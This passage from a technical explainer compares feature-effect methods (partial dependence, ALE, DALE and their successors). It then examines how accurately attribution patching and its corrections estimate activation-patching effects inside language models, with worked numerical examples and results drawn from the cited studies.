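Partial dependence has a more serious problem when features are correlated, because it combines each value of the feature with every case's other values. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) therefore describes it as most appropriate for independent inputs. *DALE* (Gkolemis, Dalamagas and Diou, 2022) illustrates the problem with a function that equals 1 − x₁ − x₂ when x₁ + x₂ is at most 1, and 0 otherwise. In the example's data, x₁ is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and x₂ always equals x₁.

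| Curve for x₁ | Change from 0 to 0.5 | Change from 0.5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | −0.375 | −0.125 |
| Average prediction for cases with that x₁ | −1 | 0 |
| Accumulated local effects | −0.5 | 0 |

Every actual case with x₁ above 0.5 has a prediction of 0, and a small change in x₁ does not alter it. The partial dependence curve still decreases over this range because it includes impossible combinations such as x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.1. Averaging only the predictions of cases with a given x₁ avoids impossible inputs but also attributes the effect of x₂ to x₁.

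### Accumulated local effects

The last row of the table comes from a method that Daniel Apley and Jingyu Zhu introduced in 2020. Accumulated local effects (ALE) are averages of finite changes over short intervals, added up along the feature's range:

1. Divide the range into K intervals, usually with about the same number of cases in each.
2. Take the cases in one interval. For each of them, subtract the prediction with the feature at the lower edge from the prediction with the feature at the upper edge, keeping the other features fixed.
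3. Average these finite changes within the interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the one of interest, and shift the whole curve so that its mean is zero.

Each case contributes only to the interval it is in, so ALE never moves a case further than the width of one interval. A case with x₁ = x₂ = 0.1 does not affect the curve near x₁ = 0.6.

The rise or fall of an ALE curve over a long distance is not the finite change for any one case, because the curve uses different cases for different intervals. In the example, the curve falls by 0.5 between x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 1, but raising x₁ alone to 1 for the case at (0, 0) lowers the prediction by 1. ALE leaves out this step because it ends far from the data, but someone asking about that step needs the finite change.

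### DALE and the width of the intervals

As the intervals shrink, the averaged finite changes become averaged slopes multiplied by the interval width. Differential accumulated local effects (DALE), the method of Gkolemis and colleagues, averages the slopes at the observed cases in each interval and multiplies by the width, without computing finite changes.

Gkolemis and colleagues argue that wide intervals make ALE evaluate the model at points far from the data. Suppose that x₂ equals x₁, which runs from 0 to 10, and that the model behaves well only where the two features differ by less than 0.5. With five intervals, ALE may move x₁ by up to 2 while x₂ stays where it is, which puts many predictions in the region where the model behaves badly. ALE needs more than 20 intervals to guarantee that this doesn't happen. DALE avoids the problem by evaluating slopes only at observed cases.

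Using more intervals does not always improve accuracy, because each interval then contains fewer cases. In a simulation with a noisy third feature, Gkolemis and colleagues divided each curve's squared error by the variance of the true curve, so a flat line at the mean would score 1. ALE's error was 100 with one interval, 0.78 with five and 0.39 with 40. DALE's error was at most 0.1 with few intervals, but both methods were inaccurate with many.

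They also trained a neural network on hourly bicycle rentals. The number of intervals hardly mattered for most features. It did matter for the hour of the day, for which they used the curve with 200 intervals as the reference.

| Intervals | ALE's error | DALE's error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.007 |
| 50 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| 25 | 0.79 | 0.03 |
| 15 | 0.83 | 0.09 |

This comparison may favour DALE. The hour takes only 24 whole values, and each of the 200 intervals is about seven minutes wide. ALE's finite changes over such short intervals are close to the slopes at the whole hours, which DALE uses whatever the interval width.

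DALE is also faster when there are many features, because one backward pass gives a case's slopes for all of them, whereas ALE needs two predictions per case for each feature. With 100,000 cases, 100 features and a network with six hidden layers, ALE took 15 minutes and DALE a few seconds. In the bicycle model, ALE was slightly faster for one feature (0.85 seconds against 1.17) but much slower for 11 (10.9 against 1.39). With DALE, the analyst can also change the intervals without recomputing the slopes.

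In return, DALE loses the exactness of finite changes. Gkolemis and colleagues prove that DALE is unbiased if the prediction is linear in the feature within each interval. Suppose instead that the prediction is x² and the interval runs from 0 to 1, so the true change is 1. If all the cases in the interval are at x = 0.9, DALE gives the slope there, 1.8, while ALE gives exactly 1. If the cases are spread evenly, the average slope is 1, so DALE is also correct.

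DALE also needs a differentiable model. Software could approximate the slopes with tiny finite changes, but DALE would then lose its speed advantage and still not work for trees. This is one reason finite-difference ALE is still used. *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (2026) uses it to explain a random forest, and summarises each curve by the difference in its height between the feature's 10th and 90th percentiles.

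### Successors to ALE and DALE

An ALE curve is still an average, so opposite effects can cancel within an interval. *RHALE* (2023) adds the standard deviation of the local effects to the curve. It also sets interval widths automatically, widening them only where the effects are nearly constant.

*Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (Heiß, Bögel and colleagues, 2026) examines how many cases these curves need. The variance from using a limited sample of n cases shrinks like 1/n for partial dependence and roughly like K/n for ALE with K intervals, because each ALE average uses only one interval's cases. With 1,000 cases and 40 intervals, that is 25 cases per average. In one simulation, the curves were calculated for a correlated feature in a deliberately overfitted boosted-tree model. With 1,250 training cases, the total variance was 0.23 for partial dependence and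 0.10 for ALE. With a separate validation set of 250 cases, it was 0.24 for partial dependence and 0.60 for ALE.

Analysts disagree about whether to calculate averaged curves on training data, which the model may have overfitted. Heiß and colleagues found that any resulting bias was negligible in their simulations and that the training set's larger size mattered more. Cross-validation, which trains several models and averages the curves calculated for each on the cases left out of its training, usually gave the lowest variance. The simulations covered only two types of model and data with few features.

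*Accumulated Aggregated D-Optimal Designs for Estimating Main Effects in Black-Box Models* (Chang and Chang, 2025) introduces A2D2E, a replacement for DALE that does not require derivatives. A2D2E places a small cube around each case and gets the model's prediction at every corner. It estimates the slope by subtracting the average prediction on the cube's lower side from the average on its upper side, then dividing by the cube's width. It then averages and accumulates these slopes as DALE does.

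The tests used nearest-neighbour models, which predict by averaging the most similar training cases and have no useful slopes. A2D2E had a smaller error than ALE in all 18 combinations of test function and correlation, and DALE had a larger error than ALE in 17. But partial dependence was the most accurate in nine of the 18, including all six with independent features. The test functions had no interactions, so all the methods estimated the same curve.

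On a smooth function similar to the one in DALE's simulation, A2D2E had almost no advantage over DALE. With five intervals, the errors were 10.03 for ALE, 1.62 for DALE and 1.60 for A2D2E, and with 40 intervals all three were about 5. A2D2E's lead over DALE never exceeded 0.02, far less than the margins of error, although Chang and Chang describe A2D2E as the best method at every number of intervals.

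The number of corners also doubles with each feature. With eight features, the most in these tests, A2D2E needs 256 predictions per case, and with 20 it needs more than a million. Chang and Chang themselves consider ALE competitive and less computationally demanding when the model is well-behaved away from the data.

ALE can also rank features by importance. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (Zhu and Apley, 2025) reports that its rankings are similar to those from Shapley and permutation methods when features are mildly correlated, and more reliable when they are strongly correlated.

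## Slopes and finite changes inside language models

A language model turns a text, called the prompt, into a score for every possible next word. It does this through many components, such as neurons and attention heads (which carry information from one position in the text to another). A component's activation is the number or list of numbers it outputs on a given prompt. Researchers who explain a model's behaviour by its internal parts want to know how much the final output depends on each activation. They can change the activation by a chosen amount and rerun the rest of the model, or they can estimate the effect by multiplying that amount by the slope of the output with respect to the activation.

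### Activation patching and attribution patching

A common test case is indirect-object identification, where the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The researcher writes a second, corrupted prompt in which a swapped name changes the right answer, then runs the model on both prompts and saves the activations.

Activation patching repeats the run on the first prompt but replaces one activation with its value from the second. The later layers then recompute their outputs. Let a be the activation on the first prompt and a + δ its value on the second, and let M be a score for the output, such as the log-probability of "Mary". The effect of the patch is

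M(a + δ) − M(a).

This is a finite change, with the activation in place of a feature and δ as the step. The researcher sets the step only indirectly, by choosing the two prompts.

Attribution patching estimates the same effect from the tangent:

∇M(a) · δ.

This multiplies the slope for each number in the activation by that number's step and adds up the products.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes two directions of patching. Noising puts a corrupted activation into the clean run and shows which activations are necessary for the behaviour. Denoising puts a clean activation into the corrupted run and shows which activations are sufficient to restore it. Unlike reversing a step for a patient, switching between noising and denoising does not exactly reverse the change, because the rest of the network comes from a different run.

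A report of a patching effect has to state whether the patch was noising or denoising, because the two can have different effects. For example, the output might be the saturated function 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂), with both activations at 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Noising x₁ alone changes nothing, since x₂ is still 1. Denoising x₁ alone raises the output from 0 to 1.

### Why cost drives the choice

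Nanda introduced the slope estimate in *Attribution Patching* because every activation patch needs its own forward pass, or run of the model. This is feasible for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small, which take 144 runs per prompt, but not for single neurons in a large model. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on one prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). Attribution patching estimates all their effects with two forward passes and one backward pass.

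Kramár and colleagues rank the components by the effects estimated from the slopes, then measure the actual effects by patching, starting from the top of the list. Patching exposes overestimates, but underestimates are more dangerous because a component whose effect is badly underestimated may rank too low to be patched.

### Early evidence on the slope estimate

In an early comparison of the two methods, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) used slope estimates of the effect of patching each connection between components to find circuits, the sets of connections responsible for a behaviour. On two of three tasks, this recovered the known circuit better than an established algorithm based on activation patching.

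The slope estimates were poor in a small model that completes Python documentation. They explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects (R² = 0.27), and the line of best fit had a gradient of 0.531. Syed and colleagues conclude that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are, but these two figures do not support that as a general rule. If the line is an ordinary least-squares fit, a gradient of 0.531 with a correlation of 0.52 (the square root of 0.27) means that the estimates and the exact effects have almost the same spread. The gradient is then well below 1 mainly because the estimates agree so weakly with the exact effects.

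For the largest outliers, however, they found real overestimation and identified its cause by moving an activation gradually from its clean to its corrupted value and plotting the output. The curve was concave, rising steeply at first and then flattening, so the tangent at the clean end overestimated the full change.

They also note that the slope is useless when researchers score a patch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the patched output probabilities are from the original ones. Without a patch this divergence is zero, its lowest possible value, so every slope is zero there and attribution patching estimates every component's effect as zero.

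### Saturated attention and its repair

The first cause of underestimates that Kramár and colleagues found is saturation. An attention head compares a query from one position with a key from every position it can draw on, and converts the resulting scores into attention weights that add up to 1. When only one key changes, its weight is a logistic function of its score, the same S-shaped curve as the patient's risk.

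Suppose an attention head gives one position a weight of 0.999 on the clean prompt, and patching the key lowers that position's score by 10. The weight falls to 0.043, a change of −0.956. The slope at 0.999 is only 0.001, so the tangent gives a change of −0.010, about a hundredth of the true change.

Their repair, part of a method called AtP*, uses a finite change for the attention weights, where curvature causes the most error, and slopes for the rest. It recalculates the attention weights exactly with the patched query or key, then multiplies the change in each weight by the slope of the output with respect to that weight. If that slope is 2 in the example, the estimate improves from −0.02 to −1.91. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two more forward passes.

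The second cause is cancellation between an activation's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is +1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, for a total of 0.1. If a slope estimate gets the direct effect right but puts the indirect effect at −1.0, its total is zero. AtP* therefore recalculates the estimates with the slopes through one layer set to zero, repeats this for each layer, and averages the absolute values of the results. This takes an additional backward pass per layer. The benefit shrinks when researchers average over many prompts, because exact cancellation tends to occur only on particular prompts.

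In tests on models with up to 12 billion parameters, AtP* found the most important components with fewer exact patches than the other methods, but it can still miss some. Kramár and colleagues suggest patching random subsets of the components it did not select, which gives a statistical upper limit on the largest effect among those components.

### Adding the curvature

AtP* repairs two specific faults. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, treat the error in general. They split it into two parts:

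M(a + δ) − M(a) − ∇M(a) · δ = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder.

H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of M with respect to the numbers in the activation. When the activation is a single number, ½ δᵀHδ is the curvature term f″(x) × h² / 2. The remainder is at most L‖δ‖³ / 6, where ‖δ‖ is the length of the step and L is an upper bound on how fast the curvature changes along the step.

An activation with 1,000 numbers has a million second derivatives, but software can compute the curvature term without listing them. It calculates the slopes, multiplies them by δ and adds up the products, then differentiates this sum. The result is Hδ, a Hessian-vector product, and multiplying it by δ gives the curvature term. On Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, this raised the computing time from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds per prompt.

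The correction can overshoot if the step is large. Zhang and Wang therefore also divide the step into K equal parts, calculate a slope and a curvature term at the start of each part, and add up the results. This reduces the bound on the remainder by a factor of K². The S-shaped curve in the running example shows both behaviours, in percentage points.

| Step | Exact change | Slope only | One correction | Five smaller corrections |
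|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 35.1 | 18.0 | 32.4 | 35.2 |
| 6 units | 87.8 | 54.0 | 183.6 | 89.9 |

For six units, the single correction extrapolates from the curve's initial upward bend, and its error is nearly three times that of the slope alone.

Zhang and Wang also find that most of the relevant curvature arises downstream of the patched component. Correcting a neuron's estimate with the curvature of its own activation function gave errors above 750%. On Pythia-410M, AtP* reduced the typical error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.9%, and the Hessian correction reduced it to 1.0%. But they patched the heads' outputs, while the main fix in AtP* applies to queries and keys.

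The Hessian correction also works poorly under saturation. In the example with an attention weight of 0.999, one correction changes the estimate only from −0.010 to −0.060, because the curvature is nearly zero there too. Five smaller corrections give −0.99, close to the true value of −0.956.

### Results of the correction

The main comparison covers 14 combinations of model and task. For each, Zhang and Wang take the five components with the largest exact effects and divide the average error of the estimates by the range of the exact effects. In factual completion, the model supplies the next word of a factual statement. In the greater-than task, it continues "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

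| Model and task | Slope only | One correction | Five smaller corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Gemma-2-2B, greater-than | 7.41% | 0.62% | not tested |
| Pythia-410M, factual completion | 68.65% | 65.58% | 64.41% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual completion | 60.82% | 56.97% | 56.93% |

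On GPT-2, five smaller corrections remove most of the error. On the indirect-object task with Pythia-410M, a single correction more than doubles the error, as in the six-unit example, and five bring it slightly below its original level. On factual completion, most of the error remains even after five corrections.

The paper's text gives larger error reductions than these figures show. It states that one correction reduces this error by 72–90% for attention heads and by 56–67% for neurons measured before their activation function. Those ranges match the median reductions over all components, which are a separate set of results. In the main comparison, one correction reduces the error by more than 62% in only one of the 14 cases, and the median reduction is about a quarter. The correction works well for the typical component but less well for the five with the largest effects, which a researcher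 most wants to get right. The text's range of 5–60% for the larger models does agree with the main comparison.

Integrated gradients, applied to one head at a time, averages the slopes along the patch and should converge to the exact effect as the number of points increases. But on Pythia-410M's indirect-object task, its error rose from 17.26% with 10 points to 18.47% with 35, so some of the remaining error probably has a source other than the step size.

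Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 detects repeated words, which helps the model identify the indirect object. Its exact effect is 0.765, the seventh largest of the 144 heads. The slope estimate is only 0.174, which ranks it 27th, so a researcher who verified only the top 20 estimates would miss it. One correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

### The reliability score

Zhang and Wang propose a score that warns of such errors without an exact patch. It divides the size of the curvature term by the size of the slope estimate:

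R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 × |∇M(a) · δ|).

A score near 0 means that the slope estimate is reliable, and a score near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. For the misranked head, R is 1.32. For a change of two units on the patient's curve, R is 14.4 / 18 = 0.8 in both directions, although the true error is 95% of the estimate for the increase and 53% for the decrease. The score differs from the true error because it omits the remainder.

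On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components tested. It caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much. In an appendix, the share flagged is 7% for the same model and threshold, presumably with a different mix of components, so a researcher can't assume that the threshold will flag only a few components.

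The score can also miss complete saturation. If the output is exactly flat around the clean activation, the slope and the curvature are both zero and R is undefined. Zhang and Wang advise checking absolute error bounds then, but these bounds require a limit on how fast the curvature changes.

They recommend calculating slopes for all components, flagging those with high scores and correcting only the flagged ones. On GPT-2 they report 97% of the full correction's gain for 28% of its computation. This reduction is hard to reconcile with the definition of R, which already contains the curvature term, so correcting a component takes a single addition once its R is known.

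Correcting each component separately takes one forward pass and two backward passes per component, while an exact patch takes one forward pass and has no error. Zhang and Wang avoid these separate passes by calculating one Hessian-vector product for all components together and reading off each component's part. But each part then includes interactions with other components. For the product x₁ × x₂ at (1, 1), raising x₁ alone by 1 adds exactly 1, as the slope predicts. A joint calculation with both steps equal to 1 adds half of the interaction to the estimate for x₁, making it 1.5.

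The score is therefore most useful for deciding which components to patch exactly. For a few dozen flagged heads, exact patching takes less computation than separate corrections and measures each head's effect directly.

### Learning the errors from a few exact patches

Slopes that predict the effects of patching well in one model may predict them poorly in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared slope-based estimates with exact patching in π0.5, a model that controls robots from images and written instructions, and found no significant correlation between them (r = 0.089). For one type of change to the input, the slopes predicted a larger positive effect than for any other type, but the exact effect was negative.

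Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use such patches to improve the estimates for components that nobody patches. Their method, Guided-AP, relies on the observation that the errors on one prompt often have the same sign. It has four steps:

1. Calculate the slope estimates for all components and sort them by size into eight equal groups.
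2. Draw a small sample evenly from the groups and patch those components exactly.
3. Take the median error in the sample and add it to every unmeasured estimate.
4. Spend the remaining budget on exact patches of the components with the largest estimates.

If the errors in a sample of five are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.40, the median is 0.03, and adding it to an unmeasured estimate of 0.10 gives 0.13. Adding the mean, 0.106, would roughly double the estimate because of one outlier. The median did better than the mean in all nine experimental settings.

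Guided-AP with 256 exact patches per layer reduced the average error on Gemma-2-9B by 17–26%, compared with using the same computing time only on the largest estimates. On Qwen3-32B it reduced the error by 14–18%, although the patches covered just 1% of the neurons in a layer. The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues calculated the shift from the components with the largest estimates instead, the error rose in eight of nine settings.

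These gains matter most to a researcher who needs accurate values for thousands of small effects. On Gemma-2-9B, simple verification already found nearly all of the ten largest effects.

Guided-AP can also use errors measured on earlier prompts. If a component's error recurs across prompts of one task, its mean measured error can correct the estimate of its average effect on new prompts. On factual completion, this reduced the error in the averages by 75–79% in two models, with no exact patches on the new prompts. The correction improves a component's average only if the mean measured error has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. On the indirect-object task in Qwen2.5-7B, the correction made the averages 52% worse. Zhang and colleagues suspect selection bias, because they had measured the components with the largest estimates on each calibration prompt.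 Where the method worked, they project that calibration saves more computation than it uses only after 500 to 2,700 prompts, so a study of 50 prompts should use exact patches.

Another version learns from Hessian-vector products computed with a random sign on each component's step, so that the interactions cancel on average. It reduced the error in the factual averages by 46%, less than exact patches did, but it improved the Qwen2.5 averages that Guided-AP had made worse.

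### Slopes at the midpoint

All of these corrections start from the slope at one end of the patch. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) instead uses the slope halfway between the two activations. For a smooth function, this removes the curvature term, because the midpoint slope is too high for one half of the step by about as much as it is too low for the other. The remaining error shrinks with the cube of the step. For a two-unit step on the patient's curve, the midpoint slope gives 2 × 17.8 = 35.6 points, and the true change is 35.1.

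They tested the size of this error as well as its order. Their test sets contain every pair of prompts in both directions, so using the slopes at the starting points amounts to averaging the slopes at both ends. In theory, the midpoint error should be about half as large as the error of that average and have the opposite sign. The signs were opposite in 880 of 882 cases, and the median ratio of the midpoint error to the average's error was −0.52.

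The test covered only the readout, the last internal state before the output, where little non-linear computation remains. Earlier in the network, or for large steps, the midpoint may work poorly. For a six-unit step on the patient's curve, the midpoint estimate is 128 points, which is further from the true 87.8 than the ordinary slope estimate of 54.

Midpoint slopes also take more compute than attribution patching. Getting one for a single head requires moving that head halfway, then running the model forward and backward, which is more work than patching the head exactly. The extra work is worthwhile when a researcher wants to predict the effects of many directions within one activation, because a single set of midpoint slopes gives first-order estimates for all of them.

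### Partial patches

Every comparison above uses the exact patch as the standard of truth, but the exact patch gives only two outputs. Like the patient's finite change, it doesn't show what happens between them. Partial patches show this by moving the activation a fraction t of the way, to a + t × δ. For the attention weight of 0.999, partial patches of the key have the following effects.

| Fraction of the patch | Attention weight | Change in the weight |
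|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.988 | −0.011 |
| 0.5 | 0.871 | −0.128 |
| 0.75 | 0.356 | −0.643 |
| 1 | 0.043 | −0.956 |
| 1.5 | 0.0003 | −0.999 |

Half the patch produces 13% of the change, and extending the patch by half adds less than 5%. A researcher with only the full patching score of −0.956 could not know either figure. Both matter to anyone who wants to use the result to steer a model, for example by weakening a component instead of replacing its activation, because moving the key halfway here would hardly affect the head.

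Syed and colleagues plotted concave curves, which have the opposite shape. A concave curve lies above its secant, so half of the patch caused more than half of the change. Such curves show why a slope estimate and a patching score disagree, which neither number shows on its own. But Syed and colleagues plotted only a few outlying connections in one small model, so their curves don't show how common either shape is.

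A full patch inserts an activation that occurred in a real run on the corrupted prompt, but a partial patch may insert a value that the model never produces on any prompt. In that case, the effect at t = 0.5 is an extrapolation, and the effect at t = 1.5 is even more of one. A full patch is not entirely natural either, since it combines an activation from one prompt with the rest of a run on another.

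A larger intervention can also mean patching more components. As with other finite changes, the effects of patching components individually do not add up to the effect of patching them together, and patching more components does not always have a larger effect. On a sentiment task in Pythia-410M, Tanyel and Ayvaz patched the activations at only two words of the sentence and got about 120% of the change caused by replacing the whole input.

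### Patching part of an activation

The same thing can happen inside one activation. For example, an activation might consist of two numbers, with the output having a slope of 1 for each. A patch that changes the numbers by (1, 0) then adds 1 to the output. This change can be split into two perpendicular parts, approximately (0.85, 0.35) and (0.15, −0.35). The first adds about 1.2 to the output and the second subtracts about 0.2. Patching only the first part has a larger effect than the full patch because it also raises the second number, which is the same in both prompts.

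One method of searching for such parts, distributed alignment search, trains a direction within the activation so that patching along it produces the desired answer. Researchers have often taken a large effect as evidence that the direction represents a concept. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained such directions at the readout of 14 models. The usual training objective rewards a larger effect, and directions trained with it had a median effect of 1.6 to 3.0 times that of the whole activation, depending on the model. When they changed only the objective, so that it aimed to match the effect of the full patch, the median deviation from that effect was 3%. Most of the excess therefore came from the objective, and a researcher can detect it by patching the whole activation at the same place and reporting both effects.
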